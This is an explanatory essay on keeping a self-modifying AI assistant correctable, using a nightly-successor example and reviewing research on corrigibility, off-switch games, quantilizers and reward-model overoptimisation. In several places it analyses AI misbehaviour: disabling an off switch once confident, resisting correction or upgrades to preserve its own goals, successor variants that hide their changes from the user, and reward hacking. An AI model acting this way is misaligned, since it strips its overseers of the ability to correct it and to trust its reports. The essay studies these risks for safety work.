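Byrnes answers that an AI might become dangerous before it becomes good at keeping its goals stable. He also doubts that "95%" is well defined. An AI that does everything its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs, looks more than 99.9% corrigible but would still resist any attempt to remove that exception. Shah is right that the problem is general, but the basin argument was supposed to explain why corrigible systems in particular would recover from drift. The frog example shows that nearly correct behaviour doesn't guarantee recovery. Byrnes also suggests saving an early version of the AI, running it from time to time and letting it reverse changes it judges harmful. For Ines's assistant, that would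 mean giving $J_1$ a veto, and any errors in $J_1$ could affect which changes it reversed.

*Schelling shifts* can lead to the same result more gradually. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* defines one as a failure to foresee that changing a parameter will make the next version more willing to change it again. In the essay's example, an agent weakens a safety constraint to 95% of its original strength in order to work faster, sure that this is still safe. The next version applies the same reasoning to its own level and lowers the constraint to 90.25%, which is lower than the first version would have accepted. At that rate, 21% of the original strength is left after thirty nights.

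This example is the recurrence with $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$, where $e$ is the share of the constraint already lost. It settles at $e = 1$, a total loss. So having $a$ below 1 does not ensure safety, because $e$ can still settle at an unacceptable level. The loss comes sooner if weaker constraints also make later versions take bigger steps.

A commenter on the essay replies that almost any AI would want to avoid value drift, so it already has an incentive to solve the problem. The essay's author answers that an AI of about human intelligence could mistakenly think a small change is safe. Both can be right, because a Schelling shift by definition requires a failure of foresight, which Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes does not happen. Ines's assistant could partly guard against drift with little effort by measuring every variant against the version she last approved and stopping once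 the total change reaches 5%, but this protects only the constraints that someone has thought to measure.

*Value drift threat models* suggests why drift might favour some values over others. Traits such as building tools and seeking power are useful to every successor, so they persist. Caring about humans is more fragile, because each successor may have a slightly different idea of what it involves. An AI that noticed the change might even see it as moral progress, much as people see the abolition of slavery. These are scenarios, not evidence, but the last one is a problem for Christiano's argument, because an AI won't correct a change it considers an improvement.

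A designer can't predict each choice of a successor cleverer than itself, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that install a successor only after proving it safe. The natural proof would show that the successor acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. In the paper's basic setup, an agent can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, so each generation can prove less than the last. The paper offers partial solutions to this problem.

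Ines's assistant doesn't work by formal proof, so the theorem doesn't limit it directly. It has to rely on samples and predictions, which leave some chance of a bad successor every night, and that chance adds to $b$.

### When an uncertain AI stops asking

The assistant could also keep the error down by asking Ines before it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when an AI has a reason to do so. A robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The action is worth $U$ to the human, switching off is worth 0, and the robot wants to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what $U$ is. If the human always decides correctly, the robot's incentive to leave the decision to her is

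$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

The first term is what the robot gains by proposing the action rather than switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by proposing the action rather than taking it immediately. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot never gains by disabling the off switch, because a human who judges correctly uses it only when that helps her.

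Suppose a variant is worth 1 to Ines if it suits her, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if it isn't installed. If she always decides correctly, an assistant that is 70% confident in the variant expects 0.4 from installing it at once and 0.7 from asking her first. At 99% confidence the figures are 0.98 and 0.99, so asking adds little. If Ines instead decides wrongly 5% of the time, asking is worth 0.65 at 70% confidence, still more than 0.4. At 99% confidence it is worth 0.94, so the assistant expects to do better by installing the variant without asking. In this example, it stops asking once its confidence exceeds her 95% reliability, even if that confidence is unjustified.

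Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for a robot whose belief about $U$ is normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is how quickly the human's chance of approving an action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to ask when it is uncertain and the human is discerning, and less when she overrides it often. In their example of justified refusal, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

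Making the assistant permanently unsure has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerated uncertainty lowers the value a robot can produce, and lowers it more when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their model covers only a single decision in which the human is the only source of information. An assistant that can read Ines's mail has other sources, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves guarantees for games with several steps and incomplete information, using a design that makes deference a separate objective in a strict ranking of five.

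Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that once an AI has learned all it expects to learn from a person, it has no further reason to defer, and any error left in its conclusions becomes permanent. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. A commenter arguing with Jeremy Gillen thinks this fear is exaggerated. If people try to shut down a confident AI in a way that it considered a one-in-a-billion event, the commenter argues, an AI that reasons well should suspect that its list of hypotheses is incomplete and look for new ones. On this view, it stops listening only to people whose demands have become unreasonable. Gillen replies that corrigibility is meant to keep a system correctable even when its designers have made mistakes.

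Gillen's reply is stronger for the cases that matter here. An assistant that considers only "Ines wants evening calls" and "Ines doesn't want evening calls" can become nearly certain of one, even though she wants the school's calls and not the client's. It will recover if it can think of the missing hypothesis, but an assistant with a wrong model of her may be unable to. Christiano also expects deference based on inferring values to fail when the model is misspecified. The AI he describes turns off because Ines prefers it to, so the result about uncertainty neither supports nor refutes his argument.

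### Faults that testing doesn't reveal

Self-correction also requires someone to notice the error. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that developers working by trial and error will quickly fix the faults they can see, then stop making progress before they reach the most important ones. Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, but preparing for the storm requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system will change as it learns, gains options and redesigns itself. They may even lose evidence, since training against a bad behaviour can remove the behaviour and leave its cause.

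In the recurrence, $a$ may be low for visible errors and high for hidden ones. Suppose the assistant starts with an error of 1.0. Tests reveal 0.9 of it, and that part halves every round, so the tests show steady progress throughout. They miss the other 0.1, which grows by 5% a round. The total error falls to about 0.15 by round 7 and then climbs. It is 0.43 at Ines's first checkpoint, still less than half the starting error, and 1.87 at her second.

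Christiano could reply that the AI will report problems that people miss. Gillen expects this to help only a little, because before a major change the AI, like the researchers, can only guess at the effects, and afterwards it may no longer want to help. A commenter asks why there couldn't be a period in between, when the AI has begun to notice a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen concedes that there could be for some faults, such as a gradual change in how much the AI thinks its overseer knows, but expects many changes of mind to be too quick. Another commenter compares such a change to losing religious faith, which often takes years and passes through recognisable stages of doubt.

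This exchange does not refute Gillen's mechanism, but it weakens the essay's conclusion that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen reached that estimate by imagining possible designs and counting the ways they could pass every test and later go wrong, and he acknowledges that this method could overstate the risk. The estimate also concerns an AI that has helped to run ten large research projects. An assistant that handles mail will usually face smaller changes, and more of its faults should show up while Ines can still correct them.

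### When the user is wrong about what she wants

In Christiano's argument, the target is the user's preferences, but the user may be wrong about them. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that a person and a corrigible AI form a system that may start with distorted values. The person may give too much weight to a current ideology, prefer advisers who agree with them, or be careless about new experiences that AI makes possible. For the pair to converge on the person's true values, those values would also need a basin of attraction. If they have one, an AI that tries to learn them directly could benefit from it as well, which removes much of corrigibility's advantage.

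Without a second basin, the assistant settles at its user's current judgement, including any error in it. Suppose the assistant closes 20% of the distance to Ines's current judgement each night, and her judgement is 0.5 away from her considered preferences. The assistant's distance from her considered preferences then follows $e_{t+1} = 0.8\,e_t + 0.1$, the same equation as in the table's first column. The assistant corrects its own errors, but its distance settles at 0.5, which is her error. Only she can reduce that, for example by reviewing the log and recognising that she regrets the client calls. An assistant that also influences her judgement could move it further from her considered preferences.

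One reply to Dai is that a corrigible AI at least avoids making a mistaken guess permanent. Dai is not convinced, because a user who dislikes objections can make their own mistakes permanent, and an AI that had learned the user's values explicitly might let others inspect them and notice the problem. Another commenter suggests that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, and that a system could converge if it found and removed mistakes in its own reasoning faster than it added new ones. In the recurrence, that condition is $(1-a)\,e_t > b$. It holds while the error is large but fails once the error reaches its settling point, so the system gets near the target but doesn't reach it unless $b$ also shrinks.

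### Declining to build a successor

All of these arguments assume that the AI keeps replacing itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would often prefer not to, because a more capable successor threatens it the way advanced AI threatens people. Giving the successor the same training objective wouldn't solve this, since training can produce goals that only resemble the objective. Salib cites an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests but that learned to value collecting keys. When the researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. In Salib's main illustration, an AI trained to make paper clips has come to care about bending metal, and its successor might come to care about casting it. The first AI would then consider the successor a failure, even though it would make more paper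 clips.

Whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning its successors. Salib considers all six orders and thinks the most likely is that AI first recognises the risk, then becomes able to improve itself, and solves alignment last. An AI that followed this path would stop at roughly human-level ability until it could make its successors safe.

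The argument applies only partly to Ines's assistant. Its selection rule runs every night whether or not the current version would choose to have a successor, so it can decline only if "install nothing" is one of the candidates. An AI that refused upgrades to protect its own goals would also be resisting correction, which is the opposite of what Christiano has in mind. But a corrigible assistant could use similar reasoning on her behalf, and keep the current version whenever it can't tell whether a new one would serve her better. Keeping the current version prevents new copying errors but leaves the old ones in place. It also prevents the assistant from adapting, so the version that was right for Ines in January will begin to suit her less well when she starts her evening course.

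## Designs that ask the user selectively or limit how hard the AI selects

An assistant that keeps adapting to Ines needs information from her, but it may not need much. Suppose it starts with half a million equally likely hypotheses about her preferences, one of which is right. If each yes-or-no answer ruled out half of the remaining hypotheses, about nineteen answers would identify the right one. Gwern thinks the main ways people differ in personality and moral values amount to perhaps thousands of bits of information, and an ideal yes-or-no answer supplies one bit. A thousand such answers, at three a day, would take eleven months.

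The strongest argument for sparse feedback is that a few answers can be enough if they address the right questions. Scheduling a review for a fixed date doesn't help identify those questions, so some designs let the assistant decide when to ask. Others limit how far it can go wrong without asking, or give it a reason to accept correction afterwards.

### Learning from the situations the assistant creates

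Imitation learning trains a system to act as an expert would. The simplest version trains on records of the expert at work, which contain few of the expert's mistakes and none of the learner's. If Ines never double-books herself, her records don't show how she would repair a double booking. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps. This is because one error leads to unfamiliar situations, where the learner makes more errors.

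Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

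In a kart-racing game, training on more of a human driver's laps did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

DAgger is a no-regret algorithm, meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. From this, Ross and colleagues derive a guarantee for the best policy it produces, $\hat\pi$:

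$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best policy in hindsight. The factor $u$ is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $T = 30$, an error rate of 1% and $u = 1$, the term that grows with time is 0.3, compared with 9 for simple imitation.

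DAgger's guarantee is relative to the available policies, so if none of them behaves much like Ines, $\epsilon_N$ is large and DAgger finds only the best of a poor set. The advantage also disappears if one mistake can spoil everything that follows, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$. DAgger also requires a lot of feedback, since the expert labels every situation the learner reaches, about a thousand per lap in the kart game. The result supports collecting feedback in the situations the learner reaches, but it doesn't establish how little feedback would be enough.

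### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that asks fewer questions. It also drops earlier theory's assumption that the learner can start afresh, as a kart can after a fall. That assumption would not hold for Ines's client relationships, which can't be restarted.

Their learner keeps a set of hypotheses about the person it imitates. Each hypothesis $h$ gives a probability $p_h(a)$ that the person would take action $a$, and the learner reweights the hypotheses whenever the person acts. It then takes the set $H$ of hypotheses that still have substantial weight and acts on the lowest probability any of them gives:

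$$P(\text{take } a \text{ unaided}) = \min_{h \in H} p_h(a), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{h \in H} p_h(a)$$

Suppose one hypothesis is that Ines accepts 90% of evening calls from the client, and another is that she accepts 10%. The assistant accepts such a call with probability 0.1, declines it with probability 0.1 and asks her with probability 0.8. It asks only when the hypotheses differ, so if she accepts 95% of the school's calls under both, it handles those without asking. It would also do so if she accepted half of them under both.

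Because the learner takes the minimum, as long as the true hypothesis is in $H$, it is never more likely to take an action unaided than Ines is to take it, so it never does anything she would never do. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero over time.

One test of the method uses a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner has about half a million hypotheses, and a client leaves once the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked about 487 questions per run, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a restaurant, and no client left. Occasional questions can therefore be enough when the learner's hypotheses include the true one.

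The theorem alone is much weaker. It bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and with the simulation's settings and equal initial weights, that bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The proof shows that questions eventually become rare, but not that this happens within a human lifetime. A designer can lower the bound by dropping unlikely hypotheses sooner, but this raises the risk of dropping the true one.

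Cohen and colleagues say that a main weakness of the method is that one of its hypotheses must be true, which is infeasible in many real settings. This requirement is harder to meet when the user changes. The theory allows for people who change, so it can handle Ines's evening course if one hypothesis predicts it. But until October, the hypothesis that she changes in October makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that she never changes. The assistant would need a separate hypothesis for each possible date, each with a small initial weight, and would have to keep them all. The method also copies what Ines does, including taking the client calls she regrets.

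### Letting real answers choose the successor

Gwern builds the Guardian Angels proposal, last revised in June 2026, on guarantees of this kind. Imitating one particular person avoids having to decide what is good for everyone. On this view, nobody has to solve value drift in general, because the drift only has to be slow and subtle enough not to matter much within one lifetime. The system asks the user whenever it is unsure. Gwern expects this to allow more than 99% autonomy, with many questions at first and later a few hard ones a day. Those few questions cover a small share of the system's decisions, but they add up to about ninety answers a month, compared with one review from Ines.

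"Slow enough" is a demanding standard for a system that replaces itself every night, or about 18,000 times in fifty years. If total drift must stay below 5% and every replacement errs in the same direction, each must add less than 0.0003%. If the errors are independent and point in random directions, they partly cancel, and each can be about 135 times larger. A judge with a fixed flaw produces errors in the same direction, so the stricter limit applies when such a judge selects the successor.

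In the prototype that Gwern describes, the user's answers determine which models are kept. An ensemble of several models generates informative questions, and the system scores each model by how well it predicted the user's answers. It periodically drops the worst model and trains a replacement. If Ines declines a call, a model that put the probability of this at 20% scores worse than one that put it at 80%. Ines's assistant, by contrast, ranks variants by its own prediction of her rating, so a variant can win by sharing the assistant's mistakes.

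Her real answers arrive slowly, however, which limits how often a system can use them to choose between models. Suppose two models predict her answers correctly 80% and 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and a coin flip settles ties. A system that asks her three questions a day and chooses every night will pick the better model only about 60% of the time, so its choices are largely luck. If it waits a month, it will have ninety answers and pick the better model about 94% of the time.

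The rule also tests the models only on questions that the ensemble generates. Models with the same base and training data may agree on a wrong answer, and then nothing prompts the system to ask the user. Gwern also suggests having the system write notes on what the user's past statements mean and then train on those notes. This could make the problem worse, because a wrong note could teach every model the same mistake. As a partial remedy, the proposal includes a log that the system can add to but not rewrite, so that a later model can start again from it. Gwern was only beginning to explore a prototype in summer 2026, so the case for the whole system still rests on the theory.

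### Selecting less hard

Another approach limits how much selection can exploit errors in the score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the quantilizer, designed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

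Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the bound formally. If $D(a)$ is the trusted distribution's probability of action $a$, the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ is at most $D(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[c]$$

With $q = 0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, however inaccurate the score is. If one trusted variant in a thousand would do serious damage, the quantilizer picks such a variant at most one time in a hundred.

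In the earlier example, the judge has a one-in-a-hundred flaw. If the AI generates a hundred variants and picks at random from the top ten instead of taking the top scorer, it picks a flawed variant on 10% of nights instead of 63%, and the average true gain rises from 1.09 to about 1.6. Generating more variants doesn't raise that 10% if the AI still picks from the top tenth.

The bound compounds if each successor's behaviour becomes the next trusted distribution. After $n$ nights, the limit is $(1/q)^n$ times the original harm. Suppose the AI selects from the top tenth each night ($q = 1/10$), one variant in a million is harmful, and harmful variants always score highest. Their share can rise to one in 100,000 after the first night, one in 1,000 after the third, and all of them after the sixth. By the thirtieth night the limit is $10^{30}$ times the original harm, which is too high to offer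 any protection.

To keep the monthly factor at ten, the assistant would have to discard only the worst 7% of variants each night and choose from the rest. If the judge is exact and the variants follow the normal distribution used earlier, this lowers the average nightly gain from about 1.8 to 0.15. The alternative is to generate every night's candidates from the last version that Ines approved. The factor then stays at ten for each night's choice, but the assistant can't build on its own improvements until she approves a new starting point.

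Repeated choices can lead to harm even if the trusted distribution stays fixed. Suppose three changes are harmless separately but together remove Ines's ability to undo a booking, and each appears in a tenth of trusted variants. Under the trusted distribution, all three appear in a row one time in a thousand. If each scores high enough, a 0.1-quantilizer picks them every time. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a form of independence between costs. That assumption is likely to fail when the harm comes from several changes together.

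The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution being reasonably safe. *When to use quantilization* argues that teachers may leave some failures out of a reward function, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. Ines often takes client calls she regrets. A quantilizer based on her behaviour protects her less from habits like this than from strange behaviour, because it only limits expected harm to ten times what her own behaviour causes, which is already high.

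Carey shows that the guarantee can fail if the score can also underrate actions without limit, because hidden benefits can then cancel hidden harms in the trusted average while the top tenth contains only the harms. In tests in three simulated environments, approximate quantilizers, trained on the highest-scoring human attempts, did better on the true goal than systems that maximised a flawed score. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better in one environment, at $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only environment where the guarantee applied.

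For Ines's assistant, the hardest part may be finding a trusted distribution, because there are records of how people answer mail but not of how a sensible person rewrites an AI. MIRI notes that a quantilizer avoids handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be very unusual under the trusted distribution. That protection may not apply to a system that replaces itself every night, since building a successor is routine there.

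### Making successors accept correction

A wrong successor does less harm if Ines can still correct it, but most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, removes this incentive by changing the agent's reward:

1. Give the agent a free option to reject any update to its goal.
2. Predict how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent rejected updates.
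3. Reward the action by that prediction, whether or not the agent actually rejects updates, and ignore later rewards.
4. Add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting updates.

Suppose an honest variant is worth 10 by the assistant's current goal, but Ines's next review is likely to change that goal, at an expected loss of 4. A variant that hides its changes from her avoids that loss, but building it reduces its value by 1. The assistant would ordinarily prefer the hiding variant, by 9 to 6. After the transformation, the honest variant earns $10 + \delta$ and the hiding one at most $9 + \delta$. Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives no incentive to avoid proper updates and doesn't reduce performance before the first update arrives. The performance proof assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to the agent's goal.

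Inaccurate predictions don't remove the incentive to accept updates, because the same prediction applies whether the agent accepts or rejects them. This is useful for an assistant with a poor model of Ines. But the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from avoiding updates when it loses nothing by doing so. If a variant's monthly summaries happen to be vague and it loses nothing as a result, Ines may miss what she needs to correct. Hudson acknowledges that the motive to keep the human informed has to come from the original goal, and that permanent damage may occur before an update.

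Hudson covers successors by extending the free option to updates of every agent that the first one creates, and by penalizing the creation of any agent that lacks the same property. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that would create such an agent. Ines's assistant can tell when it installs a successor, but not which new weights would make the successor resist her. In two small grid-world experiments, agents trained with the transformed reward usually accepted a shutdown or a change of goal as intended. Hudson has not tested the method on language models.

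Nayebi extends the guarantee for ranked objectives to agents that create further agents. The five objectives, in order, are deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each of the first four has enough weight to override the task. If the agent learns these objectives imperfectly, the theorem bounds the probability that it ever acts without approval, lies, or takes an irreversible step.

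The theorem's conditions can hold only if $\alpha_4 > 8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha_4$ is the weight on avoiding irreversible effects and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. So $\gamma$ must be below one ninth, and the agent must value the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one. The bound on failure then grows about ninefold or more with each round, and over thirty rounds it multiplies any learning error by more than $10^{27}$. The bound is informative for an agent with perfect objectives and planning, or for one that runs for a few rounds.

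Two further assumptions matter more for the assistant. First, every new agent inherits the five objectives by definition, so the theorem does not cover a successor whose values differ slightly from its predecessor's. Second, because deference comes first, the agent waits for human approval before every action, which is close to the opposite of sparse feedback. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules, but that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A checkpoint provides such a limit, though the check would need a program that models the assistant's surroundings, including Ines.

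### How selection can weaken the safeguards

All of these designs rely on the user, and users who answer wrongly or change their minds would be a problem even for an assistant that never modified itself. Self-selection makes it less safe to assume that the assistant knows when it is unsure. Ines dislikes interruptions, so a judge that accurately predicts her ratings will favor variants that ask fewer questions. Some of those variants ask less because they understand her better, and others because they are overconfident. The judge can easily count interruptions, but the mistakes that a question would have prevented may not show up for weeks. If each night's winner asks 10% fewer questions than the last, three questions a night become about one a week by the end of the month.

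The other safeguards can weaken in the same way. A list of hypotheses that includes the true one at first may not include it after thirty changes of weights. A trusted distribution is no longer trustworthy if it shifts with each successor, and a rule that successors must accept correction fails if it is copied only approximately.

A designer can reduce this strain by preventing the assistant from changing the rule for when to ask, the log of Ines's actual answers, and the last version she approved. New variants would then have to predict her past answers, including answers to questions they would not have asked. But the assistant can't get better at deciding when to ask until Ines, or someone acting for her, changes the rule.

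## Experiments that optimise a learned stand-in for human preferences

Experiments can measure how much harm a judge's mistakes do in practice. Researchers train a judge on examples of what people prefer, optimise a language model against it, and check the results against a standard they trust more. Most of this work improves a model's answers rather than choosing between whole successors, and none of it follows one user for months. The experiments test the judge, the selection step and, in one case, the effect of fresh feedback between rounds.

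### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts its weights until the scores predict the marks. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_0$ to answer $y_1$ on prompt $x$:

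$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\right)}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95% of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions. If Ines's assistant judged variants this way, it could identify which of the eight she would like best, but it would also have to score the current version to determine whether she would like any of them.

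Developers then optimise against the scores. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the highest scorer, which leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods shift the answers away from the ones people compared, so the reward model has to score answers unlike its training examples. Researchers usually measure this shift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. It is zero when optimisation leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, and it grows as the new probabilities move further from the old ones.

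### Optimising against one fixed judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer keeps optimising a language model against the same reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It compared pairs of answers to produce 100,000 labels. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised language models against them, tracking how the gold model scored the language models' answers.

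The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one curve to each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ reflects how fast over-optimisation erodes it. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the RL formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it on a run up to $n = 60{,}000$.

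Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher peaks. A larger language model exploited the same reward model no more than a smaller one did, though the experiment compared only two sizes. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had no measurable benefit beyond stopping the optimisation earlier. If that holds for Ines's assistant, a penalty on large changes would help only if someone set it to stop the assistant near the peak.

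Selecting a successor can apply far more pressure than selecting an answer. Suppose that every night the assistant trains its successor to reproduce the best of eight of its own answers, as scored by one fixed judge, and that the training works perfectly. On the second night, each of those eight answers is already the best of eight, so the successor learns to produce the best of 64 of the original assistant's answers. By the sixth night it would be producing the best of 262,144, well past the largest test Gao and colleagues ran, and by the thirtieth, the best of about $10^{27}$.

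The experiment's main limitation is that its "true" score came from a model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between labels and what people want, for instance when labellers choose an answer that only looks right. The experiment also involved no feedback after the initial labels.

The amount of feedback matters most for a user who gives little of it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. At three comparisons a day, Ines would need almost two years to give that many. A modern assistant might need fewer, since it could start with a judge that already predicts people's preferences in general and learn only how hers differ. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the size of the preference dataset. A designer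 would need something like that to work out how often Ines has to answer.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model and instead train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve used for RL fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging which answers were better. Correcting for answer length, a feature that models often exploit, did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

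### What fresh feedback repairs

Gao and colleagues also predicted what would happen if a developer stopped $k$ times to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds raises the final gold score by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Under these assumptions, each round gains as much as the first, so four rounds gain four times as much as one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds but left testing this to others.

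Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In each, a small language model (410 million parameters) wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair. A new reward model learned from these choices, and the language model then trained against it for 6,000 steps. None of the new feedback came from people.

The fresh feedback helped. With only one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. With repeated rounds that each restarted from the original model, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the gold model's over successive rounds. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

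Wolf and colleagues varied what each round took from earlier ones:

| What carries over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's, a sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward models | The latest one, or several combined by averaging scores, taking the lowest score or averaging weights | Combining small reward models gained little; larger ones benefited more |
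| Language model | Restart from the original, continue from the latest, or start from a blend | Restarting from the original was most reliable |

The choice of which language model each round starts from matters most for a system that replaces itself. With comparisons sampled from all rounds, models that restarted from the original improved every time. Models that continued from their latest version over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made their answers less varied, so later rounds had less to learn from. Blending the old and new versions gave steady improvement on average but could not correct the runs that had over-optimised most.

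Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the latest model, the arrangement that did worst here. This result does not quite refute the formula, because Wolf and colleagues trained for the same number of steps whether or not the gold score had already peaked. Shorter rounds might have kept each model recoverable, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who does not restart. Feedback that arrives before the gold score peaks can redirect the next round, while later feedback improves the judge but the damaged model may be unable to benefit.

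Ines's assistant continues from its latest version every night and gets her feedback after thirty selections. The experiment suggests it would be better to keep all her past answers, retrain the judge on them at each checkpoint, and build new candidates from a version that predates the problem. Her answers would then preserve what was learned from month to month, but the assistant would lose any improvements it couldn't relearn from them.

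It is uncertain whether this process ever reaches a stable reward model. A reward model is stable if optimising against it and then retraining it on the resulting answers gives back the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues cite conditions under which repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable reward model. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers, but they say RL generally fails to meet it.

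### Models that judge themselves

A new round of training can happen without any new human judgement. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) described modern training as many rounds in which a reward model or a language model scores freshly generated answers. A model can even score its own answers.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B generate several answers to a prompt, score them, and train on pairs of better and worse ones. The judging prompt, reproduced in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), told the model to award up to five points for qualities such as relevance and usefulness. After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model picks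 the winners. It also got better at judging. So three rounds of self-selection can help, at least when the standard is general quality as judged by a language model, rather than the preferences of a particular user.

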